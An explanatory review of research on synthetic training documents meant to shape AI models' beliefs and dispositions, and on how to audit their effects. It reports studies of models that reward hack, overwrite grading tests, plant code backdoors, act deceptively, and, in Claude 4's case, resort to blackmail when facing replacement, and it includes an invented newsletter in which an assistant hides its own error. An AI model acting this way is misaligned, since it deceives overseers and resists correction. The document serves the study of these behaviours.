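# Auditing Synthetic Training Documents Written to Shape an AI Model's Dispositions

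## What the documents are and what an audit has to show

A synthetic training document is a text that one language model writes and a developer uses to train another. It resembles ordinary material from the web, such as a blog post, a podcast transcript, a short story or a student's report. Some of these documents are meant to change what a model treats as true. Others describe an AI assistant that, for example, is honest or accepts being shut down, and the developer hopes that the trained model will act like that assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now uses such documents to train the models it releases, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues report in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026).

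Such training targets a disposition, which is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones that never came up in training. An audit checks whether the documents changed the disposition in the intended direction and whether they changed anything else.

### The stages of training

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It does this using billions of numbers called parameters, which are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. After each batch, the developer adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that came next, which lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). The result is a base model, which continues a text in whatever style it began.

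Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised finetuning, the developer applies the same formula to example conversations in which an assistant answers well. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase, typically one that mixes general text with more specialised data than that used in pretraining, and that has a token count between those of the other two stages.

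Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the proportions because the institute released all of the models' data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the times below, which are for the version with 32 billion parameters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the post-training token count, which is for the whole family.

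| Stage | Text | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | about 44.5 days |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, run twice and merged | about 1.5 days |
| Extension to long inputs | 100 billion tokens | about 1 day |
| Post-training | about 45 billion tokens | about 9 days |

Other developers divide training differently. SmolLM3, another open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining and 3.2 trillion in midtraining, compared with 37.5 billion in post-training.

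Synthetic documents are most often used in midtraining. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment midtraining as training a base model on pretraining-style documents with alignment-relevant content, generally before supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. The documents have no user and assistant turns, and the model learns from them by next-token prediction, as it did from web text. Baines and colleagues mix them one to one with ordinary pretraining text to keep the model from forgetting what it already knew. Training on such documents at any stage is called synthetic document finetuning, or SDF. Some researchers apply SDF to a finished assistant, which is quicker but leaves out the later post-training that might undo the effect.

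### From a specification to a corpus

Most of this work follows the pipeline in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025). Their purpose was to insert false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, and measure how firmly a model then held them. The pipeline starts with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true, and a list of key facts drawn from it. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it online, expands each type into several specific ideas, and drafts several documents for each idea. A model then critiques every draft and rewrites it to be more realistic and more consistent with the universe context. The pipeline usually produces 40,000 documents, and the target model is trained once on each.

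Ten facts, twenty document types per fact, twenty ideas per type and ten drafts per idea make 40,000 documents from a description a few pages long, so an early mistake can end up in thousands of texts. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem. Two months after publication, they added a note saying that a bug had kept their code from ever passing the universe context to the model that wrote the drafts, which made some drafts inconsistent. The revision step had been correcting these inconsistencies, so revision looked more valuable than it was. Once the bug was fixed, the benefit of revision was more modest, but the other results still held.

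Kutasov and colleagues use the same branching structure for a different purpose. They start from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think, behave and weigh competing goals. A model lists about a hundred document types, splits them into several thousand subtypes (one is a French podcast with a sceptical view of AI progress), and writes drafts for each. A fresh copy of the model rewrites every draft with access to the constitution, and a scoring step then discards those that still conflict with it. The writing model's instructions forbid invented facts about the outside world, since the trained model might repeat them. They also ask for some documents that criticise the constitution and ban a handful of overused names, including Chen and Smith. The finished corpus, which includes some fictional stories, has more than 300 million tokens.

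A useful document can differ only slightly from a harmful one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the specification contains this sentence: "The assistant reports its own mistakes to the person it works for, including mistakes nobody else would find." A pipeline might turn it into the following.

> *From a newsletter for bookkeepers.* We moved our monthly reconciliation to an AI assistant in the spring. In the third week it told us, unprompted, that it had entered one supplier's invoice twice and that the report we had already filed was out by £412. Colleagues at other firms tell me the assistant reports its errors to them every time, however small.

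A careless pipeline, or a researcher who wanted a comparison, might produce this instead.

> *From a newsletter for bookkeepers*  
> We moved our monthly reconciliation to an AI assistant in the spring. In the third week, a clerk found one supplier's £412 invoice entered twice. The log showed that the assistant had caught the duplicate a day earlier and changed another line to hide it. Colleagues at other firms have seen this too, and they tell me the assistant does it every time, however small the error.

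The two share a genre, a topic and most of their vocabulary, so a keyword search for "mistakes" or "AI assistant" would not tell them apart. Neither contains a conversation for the model to imitate. They differ in the tendency they attribute to the assistant, which can be enough to change how a model behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents which discuss a model's habit of gaming its scoring system, without demonstrating it, could strengthen or weaken that habit in a model trained on them.

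### Why developers describe behaviour as well as demonstrate it

One way to teach a model a behaviour is to train it on thousands of conversations in which the assistant does the right thing. Baines and colleagues give two reasons why this can fail. The first is that nobody can write a demonstration for every situation a deployed model will meet, and the model may act badly in the situations left out. Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely what went wrong with Claude 4, whose safety training consisted almost entirely of chat. When testers put the model in charge of a fictional company's email and told it that it would be replaced, it sometimes resorted to blackmail.

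The other problem is that demonstrations can fit more than one lesson. In a toy experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) finetuned two copies of a small base model on identical chats that expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. A liking for either affordable things or American things would explain these preferences. Before the finetuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. The documents determined which of these lessons each copy took from the chats. After finetuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

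Another argument for documents is that an essay or a story can explain the reasons for an action at length, which is awkward in a chat transcript. Kutasov and colleagues also hypothesize that a base model usually acquires knowledge from documents and mostly learns from chats how to use it. They still train on demonstrations as well as documents.

### The questions an audit must answer

A developer who has trained on such a corpus needs answers to six questions.

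1. Do the documents describe the behaviour the developer had in mind? A pipeline can drift from its specification, and a specification can be ambiguous to begin with.
2. Does the model learn the content? Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim across a wide range of contexts, which is a stricter test than recitation.
3. Does behaviour move in the intended direction, when the model has something to decide and not only a question to answer about itself?
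4. Does the change last through later training, and does it reach situations unlike anything in the text?
5. Does anything unintended come with it, such as lost ability, a new bad habit, or a trait of the model that wrote the documents?
6. Which documents caused the change? Without an answer, a developer who finds a problem can only throw out the whole corpus or guess.

A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence on the next. For example, Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes, then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In test cases where the two led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure dropped to 13%. In conversation,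 both versions still described the charter's clauses correctly and expressed a preference for its rules over profit at roughly equal rates, so an auditor who only interviewed them would have passed both.

### Why reading the corpus is not enough

Size is the smaller obstacle to an audit, because a language model can do the reading. One person would need about 15,000 hours, or seven and a half working years, to read the 300 million tokens of the constitution corpus, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Kutasov and colleagues already use a language model to score every document.

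Even a careful reader with unlimited time could misjudge how training on a dataset will affect a model. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues collected about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant facing temptations to misbehave, much like those in their tests, and used a language model to remove every transcript in which the assistant gave in. Training on the rest lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, despite the similarity to the tests. They then generated responses to similar scenarios with extra instructions that drew out more reasoning about ethics, and training on the best version brought the rate down to about 3%. The assistant acts correctly throughout both datasets, so a reviewer who checked only for correct behaviour would have rated them the same. These datasets contain chats rather than documents, but the problem does not depend on the format.

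Reading training documents can even lead a reviewer to mistake a protective effect for a harmful one. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a model on documents full of dangerous advice. In one, an AI tells a person with jaw pain and a heavy left arm, possible signs of a heart attack, to rest and take ibuprofen. Any reviewer would flag this, but the documents attribute such conduct to a special mode, marked by an invented word, and describe the AI as safe everywhere else. The researchers then finetuned the model on harmful advice with the invented word in its instructions, and tested it without the word. On a broad set of tests, it misbehaved 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that had the same finetuning and instructions but had never seen the documents. At least in that setting, the documents had a protective effect,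 which a reviewer could not have discovered by reading them alone because it depended on the later finetuning.

### The control run and its cost

The 41% in that comparison comes from a control run, a second training run identical to the first except that it leaves out the documents under test. If B is the rate of some behaviour, the effect of the documents is B(with documents) − B(without documents). Everything else that shapes the model, from the web text to the finetuning chats, is the same in both runs, so its effect cancels out.

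Researchers differ on what the control model should train on in place of the documents. Kutasov and colleagues skip the document stage in their baseline, which is simple but leaves the control with less training overall. Baines and colleagues train the control on an equal number of tokens of unrelated text, so that a difference cannot come from the amount of training alone. The difference could still come from exposure to the topic rather than from what the documents claim about it. A further run on documents that make the opposite claims, like the second bookkeeping newsletter above, would control for that. Researchers can also test the effect of removing text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes runs that filter existing discussion of AI out of the training text, as well as runs that add synthetic documents to it. Results also vary by chance, since two runs on the same data with different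 random seeds do not behave identically. Li and colleagues trained with four seeds for their main results.

All of this is expensive at full size. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. If the documents entered at midtraining, a developer can start from the model as it stood at the end of pretraining and redo only the remaining 11.5 days. That would cost about $570,000 at the same price, or less, since the nine days of post-training included repeated runs to find good settings. If the documents were mixed into pretraining from the start, the developer has to repeat pretraining too.

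Training the largest models costs far more. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the total cost of OpenAI's final training runs for released models in 2024 at about $500 million. A control run also gives only one number for the whole corpus. To measure what each of 40,000 documents contributed this way, a developer would need 40,000 more runs, each leaving out one document, and even those would miss effects that appear only when several documents are absent together.

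Developers can run the comparison on a smaller model. Denain and Wu estimate that those final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget, and that part of the rest went on experiments at reduced scale. But a small model may respond differently. O'Brien and colleagues got their result with a model of 120 billion parameters, and it did not appear reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion from the same family. Baines and colleagues' smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed no change in behaviour at any dose of documents, while the same kind of documents steered their larger models.

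## Experiments in which description alone changed behaviour

Documents about an AI can shape a model only if training on descriptions of a character changes how the model behaves. Researchers call it out-of-context learning when a model changes its behaviour using information that appeared only in training and is not repeated in the prompt. In in-context learning, the prompt supplies the information, as when it asks for an answer in German and the model follows the instruction. If the prompt never mentions German, but the model answers in German as a chatbot that its training documents describe as German-speaking, the behaviour must come from those documents.

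### Fictional chatbots

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether description alone changes a model's behaviour. They invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, and Quokka always replies with the same sentence about being helpful. They finetuned base models, mostly versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, on descriptions of these chatbots, with no examples of their behaviour. Then they prompted the model with a chatbot's name and a question, and scored whether it continued as that chatbot would.

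At first this failed. With one sentence per chatbot, copied 300 times, the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) scored at most 6%, against 2% before finetuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised accuracy to 17%. Adding demonstrations from three other chatbots, which the model could match to those chatbots' descriptions, raised it to 37%. Current pipelines provide the variety this experiment needed by spreading each fact over many document types and ideas.

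Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-3 gave Quokka's fixed reply every time, antonyms 70% of the time and calling codes 60% of the time, but it almost never answered in German or gave Albatross's deliberately wrong answers. The average across tasks ranged from 5% to 42% depending on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt identified a chatbot only by its maker, so that the model had to combine information from two documents, the best model scored 9%. The models already knew how to do all of these tasks.

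Recalling a description was much easier than acting on it. Even the smallest models could state a chatbot's task almost perfectly when asked a new question, but mainly the larger ones could perform it. Baines and colleagues found a similar gap in their shipping-charter experiment.

Even a description that hardly shows in behaviour can matter later. Berglund and colleagues finetuned two copies of LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on the chatbot data, leaving the Pangolin descriptions out of one copy. They then trained both by reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin, with this reward:

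reward = sentiment (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

The prompt was in English and did not mention German. The copy without the descriptions never received the bonus and levelled off at a reward of 0.94. The other copy was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 steps and earned a reward of 9.16. A slight tendency to write in German was probably enough, because reinforcement learning strengthens any rewarded behaviour once it occurs.

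### When demonstrations point the other way

A developer's documents usually have to compete with demonstrations. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, set the two against each other. They finetuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant gives advice about broken objects but refuses to discuss injured body parts. To these they added statements that it should answer questions about certain body parts missing from the conversations. Their measure was the change in log-odds that the statements caused, with a shift in the direction of the statements counting as positive:

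effect = log [p(advice) / p(refusal)] with the statements − log [p(advice) / p(refusal)] without them

The average effect was 0.58, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A model with a 1% chance of giving advice would rise to just under 2%. Meinke and Evans give 3%, which is too high for an effect of 0.58. In a second task, they asked whether descriptions could change how often a model made an invented teacher from a given country male or female, and found that they could. The effect was again modest, and it grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters.

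The effect was small but went beyond word-matching. It persisted when the descriptions used the word "women" and the model had to produce "Female", and when the descriptions named only a country's cities and the test named the country. Still, a corpus may have very little effect against contrary demonstrations.

### Text that looks reliable

Training data contain many contradictions, so it would help a model to learn which text to rely on. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary finetuning teaches this. They gave famous people random aliases and wrote short definitions, such as "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two meaningless letter strings that served as source tags. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag always agreed with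 the accompanying questions and answers (for example, that xyz was a queen), while definitions with the other tag never did. In the second stage, the model saw new definitions without questions, so the tag was the only clue to which definitions to believe.

The model, an open 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, afterwards answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions carried the reliable tag. The gap was small but consistent over 20 random seeds. It disappeared when the researchers changed the word order so that the person's name no longer came last. On direct questions about who an alias stood for, the model did better when the definition carried a third, new tag than when it carried the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had no explanation for this.

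They did find a possible mechanism for the main effect. The gradient of a text is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the model's loss on that text fastest, and a training step moves the opposite way. A step of size η on a definition with gradient g_d therefore changes the loss on a question with gradient g_q by approximately

−η (g_d · g_q)

so learning the definition helps with the question only if the two gradients point in similar directions. During the first stage, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag came to align more closely with those of the matching questions, even for aliases that the model had not yet trained on. In other words, earlier training had changed how much the model would take from a text before it met that text.

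Berglund and colleagues found something similar with two invented news outlets. When one outlet described 75% of chatbots correctly and the other 25%, GPT-3 repeated the more accurate outlet's account of a new chatbot 92% of the time. This tested only recall, and their attempts to get the model to act on the more accurate outlet's account were inconclusive.

It is unclear how far this carries over to synthetic documents. *Story Imprinting* (2026) cites a finding by Slocum and colleagues that a source's credibility did not affect how far a model adopted its claims after finetuning. The results may differ because the tag used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues predicted which answers would be right, so attending to it helped the model. A respectable byline on a synthetic article need not predict anything else in the corpus.

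### Facts that no document states

In the chatbot experiments, at least one document stated each habit outright. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed in *Connecting the Dots* that a model can learn a fact that no training document states. They finetuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 distances between known cities and a hidden city labelled, for example, "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and no single distance identified the hidden one. When asked which city it was, the model named the right one (Paris for City 50337) 56% of the time on average across five hidden cities. It could also use what it had learned, putting 57% probability on the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

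In another task, models finetuned on single coin flips picked up some information about whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, and the researchers could tell which coin 22 of the 24 models had seen. Models finetuned on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down simple functions such as x + 14 but struggled with more complicated ones. When the data came from a mixture of two functions and didn't name what the models had to infer, they did badly but still better than the baseline. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers tried with both.

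GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt than it did after finetuning, and it essentially failed on three of the five tasks. Treutlein and colleagues take this as evidence that the model worked out the hidden fact during finetuning, rather than just recalling examples and reasoning over them at test time. A corpus can therefore teach something that a reviewer would not find in any one document. However, the finetuning used thousands of repetitive examples about one narrow fact, and the researchers doubted that models of the time could learn the far more complex inferences that matter for safety in the same way.

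### The reward-hacking documents

In January 2025, Hu and colleagues tested whether documents could change something like a model's values, which none of this earlier work had done. Their study, mentioned earlier, examined documents that discuss reward hacking, or gaming the scoring system, without demonstrating it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was used to write two corpora. The "Pro" corpus describes Claude as wanting above all to maximise reward and always exploiting flaws in the scoring. The "Anti" corpus describes Claude as putting the user's intent first and never exploiting such flaws. The corpora also differ on whether Anthropic's training environments have flaws to exploit, and whether exploiting them is the most efficient way to earn reward. Both use the vocabulary of reward hacking about equally often, so a difference between their effects is unlikely to come from the topic alone. The Pro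 corpus is larger (149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million) because it includes three extra facts linking the pursuit of reward to hacking. The difference in size probably mattered little, since most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens of training.

The researchers trained several base models on each corpus for three epochs and tested them in three settings. In each setting, they gave the model a scratchpad for its reasoning and told it that no overseer would read the scratchpad.

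- In the main test, another model wrote office-style tasks that tempt the model to cut corners, such as a glowing review of a phone with known problems. An LLM judge checked for exaggeration and similar faults. Some criteria were loose enough for a harmless answer to meet them.
- In a test of political sycophancy, a user described their politics and then asked a political question with two possible answers.
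- In a coding test, the model could see the program that would grade its work, including a flaw that let it overwrite the test.

The table gives results on the main test for Anthropic's Haiku base model and for "XL", one of the most capable models in the study.

| Model and measure | No documents | Pro corpus | Anti corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL: reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL: reasoning about how to get reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
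| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku: reasoning about how to get reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The Pro documents nearly doubled reward hacking, and the Anti documents cut it by about a quarter. However, the Pro documents did not increase hacking in the model labelled L, for reasons the researchers could not identify, and the Anti documents did not reduce it in the smallest model, which often went off task anyway.

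The Anti documents made the XL model reason about reward more than four times as often, even though it hacked less. Hu and colleagues trace this to documents arguing that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. The writers meant this as an argument for good behaviour, but it also presents reward as the goal, which is a risk for anyone writing such a corpus.

The researchers gave the Haiku models different kinds of post-training to see which effects would persist. The mildest kind rewarded only correct formatting, which left the model's character mostly unchanged. After this training, the Pro model was more sycophantic and more deceptive than the baseline. It tried to overwrite the coding test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the baseline, and was the only model that ever succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. More realistic post-training removed much of these effects.

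| Post-training | Reward hacking on the main test | Deception and test overwriting | Political sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on format only | Higher with Pro, lower with Anti | Both higher with Pro | Higher with Pro, lower with Anti |
| Supervised finetuning on chats | Slightly higher with Pro; no effect from Anti | No remaining increase | No significant effect with the production data |
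| Reinforcement learning for helpful, harmless and honest answers | Slightly higher with Pro; still lower with Anti | No remaining increase, except deceptive reasoning in one variant (1.5% against 0.1%) | Some effect in every variant, with no clear pattern |

Some of the slight increases may be noise. Hu and colleagues suggest that more of the effect remained after reinforcement learning than after supervised finetuning because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own outputs rather than from answers supplied from outside. A real pipeline uses both in sequence and would probably remove more of the effect.

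But a low rate after post-training does not prove that the documents no longer have an effect. In another experiment, the researchers finetuned models to be helpful until all of them showed very little reasoning about reward. They then trained the models in an environment that rewarded hacks as well as honest solutions. Every model hacked more, but those that had read the Pro documents reasoned about reward far more often than the rest. As with Pangolin, the documents had affected what the model would learn next. Models trained on either corpus also wrote correct code less often.

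### Recalled facts or a changed character

There are two main explanations for these results. The model may store the statement that Claude exploits flaws, retrieve it during a task, and act on it because it identifies itself as Claude. Or the documents may change the model's general expectation of how an AI assistant acts, making exploiting a flaw a more likely continuation even if the model retrieves no particular fact. *Alignment Pretraining* favours the second explanation.

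If a model is retrieving a fact, its behaviour should depend on the details of that fact, including whom it concerns, while a changed expectation should affect its behaviour more widely. The chatbot experiment looks like retrieval, because no single change of character would make the same model give antonyms under one name and calling codes under another. Hu and colleagues' documents describe only one AI, so their results fit either account. A clearer test would be to train a model on documents in which Claude exploits flaws and a second named assistant never does, then prompt it under each name and under neither. Behaviour that matched what the documents said about each name would suggest retrieval, while a similar rise in hacking in all three cases would suggest a changed expectation.

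Two recent experiments used text about people instead of text about an AI's character. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on documents about the people who use AI. One corpus portrayed users as mostly exploitative and another as mostly helpful to others. The models then played a game in which a player can send money to a partner, who may return some of it. The model trained on exploitative users sent 8 cents out of $10 to a partner who had rarely returned anything, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record, which suggests a belief specifically about people. The shift in beliefs remained when the researchers suppressed descriptions of the assistant's behaviour in the documents. The differences in both belief and trust largely remained when they limited how far the model's internal activations could drift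 from its usual assistant character.

However, the models' beliefs and choices did not always change together. With a partner described as an AI user with a good record, the two models expected nearly the same return ($14.90 and $15.20), yet the one trained on exploitative users sent $3.70 and the other about $8.60. The exploitative corpus also raised the model's own scores for traits such as manipulativeness, so the training probably changed some of the model's character as well as its beliefs.

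*Story Imprinting* gives stronger evidence for a change of character. Researchers finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about humans, 100 of which showed a helpful person giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. In ordinary chats on unrelated subjects, the model then gave harmful advice 16% of the time after a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. The rate after insults was 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories. The stories contain no facts about AI that the model could have retrieved. In other experiments, the assistant picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, as if it learned from people who resembled it. However, these stories demonstrate the behaviour, so they do not test the effect of description alone.

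Evidence from inside a model suggests that the two accounts may overlap. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, finetuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on several earlier out-of-context tasks, using a small add-on to one layer. In one task, the model learned always to choose the risky option, or always the safe one, and could then identify this tendency in itself. The add-on pushed the activations in nearly the same direction for every text, whether a training example or a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. For the safe model, that direction corresponded to words such as "cautious". Training one fixed vector and adding it to the activations produced the same generalization. Such a uniform push resembles a change of character. For the tasks about hidden cities and functions, though, the researchers added the vector only where the codename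 appeared, which is closer to looking up a fact about a name. The study did not train models on descriptive documents, so it shows how such learning can work but not how it worked for Hu and colleagues.

### From a possible effect to an intended one

These experiments establish that description can change behaviour, but not that a particular corpus will change it as its writers intend. Hu and colleagues also tested description under favourable conditions, placing all their documents together at the end of pretraining, where the facts would stand out far more than if scattered through web text.

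Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, report a case in which training documents changed a model's views but did not have the intended effect. Models that learn to reward hack can go on to misbehave in unrelated ways. An instruction in the training prompt saying that hacking is acceptable in this setting can prevent that, and the researchers tested whether documents could do the same in advance. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view, defended it in debate, and rated its own hacks more favourably. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating.

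The model trained on the documents was more misaligned than models that had never seen them. On a combined score, where higher is worse, its four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, while five runs without the documents ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. An instruction in the prompt with much the same message did work for models without the documents, keeping their scores close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

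Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model already had from pretraining. To check that documents could steer later learning at all, they wrote another 19,000 saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. The original model did not make this association, even after it learned to hack. When the model was trained on these documents first, learning to hack made it reason more about consequences. O'Brien and colleagues' protective documents fit this pattern, since they attached bad conduct to an invented word with no earlier associations.

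The explanation is still tentative because it is based on one model and one training environment, and a developer's corpus may be larger and better designed. If the explanation is right, the effect of a corpus depends partly on what the model already associated with the corpus's subject, and an auditor cannot learn that from the documents.

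## Tests of whether the model believes what it read

Before Jose and Stastny taught their model to cheat, they checked that it had taken in the documents' favourable view of reward hacking. They adapted most of their tests from research on false facts, such as a wrong oven temperature. False facts suit this research because the original model usually gives the true version, so a later answer that matches the false one probably comes from the documents.

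A model can believe what a document says about its own character and be wrong. A model trained on the first bookkeeping newsletter above may come to believe that AI assistants report their own mistakes, and may tell a user so, yet still hide a mistake of its own. This gap between belief and action is smaller for a fact such as an oven temperature, because a model that believes the figure will normally use it in a recipe.

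### Four ways to ask

For each false claim, Wang and colleagues wrote two accounts, one of a world where the claim holds and one of the real world. From these they generated four kinds of question:

- a recall question with four options, one of which matches the documents
- a forced choice between the true version and the false one
- an open question, where an LLM judge decides which version the answer fits better
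- a comparison, where the model reads both accounts, reasons about them and says which is more likely to be true

Researchers finetuned Claude 3.5 Haiku and several other models on three kinds of claims. Some were about events after the models' training data ended, such as a $5 billion AI project called Gateway (the real one was the $500 billion Stargate). Others were about earlier events, such as twelve countries bidding for the 2034 World Cup (Saudi Arabia was the only bidder). The rest contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

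Training moved answers towards the false version on the first three kinds of question. The comparison was harder to pass, and scores on it fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. High scores on the most recent events overstate the effect of training. The researchers had picked surprising true events, so the model often rated the false version as more likely even before this training.

The measures gave conflicting results for the false law of gravity. Haiku used the inverse-cube law to solve a physics problem, but recognised it as false when it compared the two accounts. The results also conflicted for a model instructed to hide backdoors in code. The documents claimed that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model almost always rejected this claim in the comparison, but still sometimes wrote such comments while planting backdoors.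 An auditor therefore cannot assume that a claim the model rejects on reflection has no effect on its behaviour.

### Pretending to believe

An independent researcher who replicated part of this work found a more basic problem with the four tests, which is that a model can score highly on them by pretending to believe a claim. The researcher trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents containing a false claim about honey going bad, and it scored between about 48% and 78% on the four tests. The original model scored 100% on all four when instructed in the prompt to pretend to believe the claim. It still scored 100%, or nearly, when the prompt also said that it had just learned something false, or gave it the true account.

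Merely stating the claim in the prompt gave a good score on recall and poor scores on the other three measures. Recall was therefore the weakest evidence of belief, but none of the four measures could detect role-play.

The researcher proposed to address this by making it dangerous for the model to pretend. A model trained to avoid harm should drop a pretence that would get someone hurt, so the next false claim was that bleach is a sports drink, and the test questions came from users about to drink it. The result was inconclusive. The finetuned model scored lower than the researcher expected, and a commenter suspected that it had never learned the claim properly.

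*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers must check an implanted belief with the same methods they would use for any other belief of a model. They must still rule out role-play and answers that depend on context.

### Belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, built a more demanding set of tests. They define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one that the model learned in ordinary pretraining, and they judge it by three criteria:

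- generality: the model uses the fact in tasks and inferences that are only indirectly related to it
- robustness: the model keeps to the fact under its own scrutiny and under attack
- internal representation: the model's activations treat the fact as they treat true statements

The experiments covered 24 false claims, each implanted separately in Llama 3.3 70B using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

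The researchers tested generality with tasks that did not mention the claim. They asked for code for a smart oven, temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate requires several steps, because a hotter oven wears out sooner and costs more to maintain. A model trained on the documents used 450°F when reasoning about such an estimate.

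To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. In a separate experiment, they let Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, reason for longer. When the question was about baking cakes, Qwen's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its answer after nearly 1,000 tokens was still 450°F. Across six claims, longer reasoning made no consistent difference, and models changed their position partway through at most about 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they firmly believe.

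The third criterion calls for a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. If h is the list of activations at the last token of a statement, the probe computes

p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researchers fit w and b on 200 statements of known truth that have nothing to do with baking. They then apply the probe to a question about oven temperature, once with 350°F as the answer and once with 450°F. The claim counts as implanted only if the probe labels 450°F true and 350°F false.

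A probe like this can miss a difference between implanted facts and real ones because its training included no implanted facts, so the researchers also trained an adversarial probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They tested the probe on each of the 60 topics in turn, after training it on the other 59. A false claim that this probe fails to detect looks the same as a true one along any direction that separates truth from falsehood on the other topics.

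The adversarial probe did not detect any of the false claims about events after the training data ended, and it missed three of the five about earlier events. It did detect the less plausible claims. The cake claim concerns general knowledge rather than a recent event, so it is the kind of claim the probe could detect, however well the claim does on the other tests.

### Documents compared with prompts and direct edits

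Slocum and colleagues compared training on the documents with two methods that take less compute. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and kept the best one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes a model's weights to redirect single associations, such as the one between cakes and 350°F.

| Method | Use in distant inferences | Under challenge | Ordinary probe | Adversarial probe |
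|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Mostly yes | Often gives way | Mostly reads the claim as true | Detects the claim |
| AlphaEdit | Mostly no | Gives way | Poor result | Detects the claim |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly yes | Mostly holds | Mostly reads the claim as true | Misses the most plausible claims |

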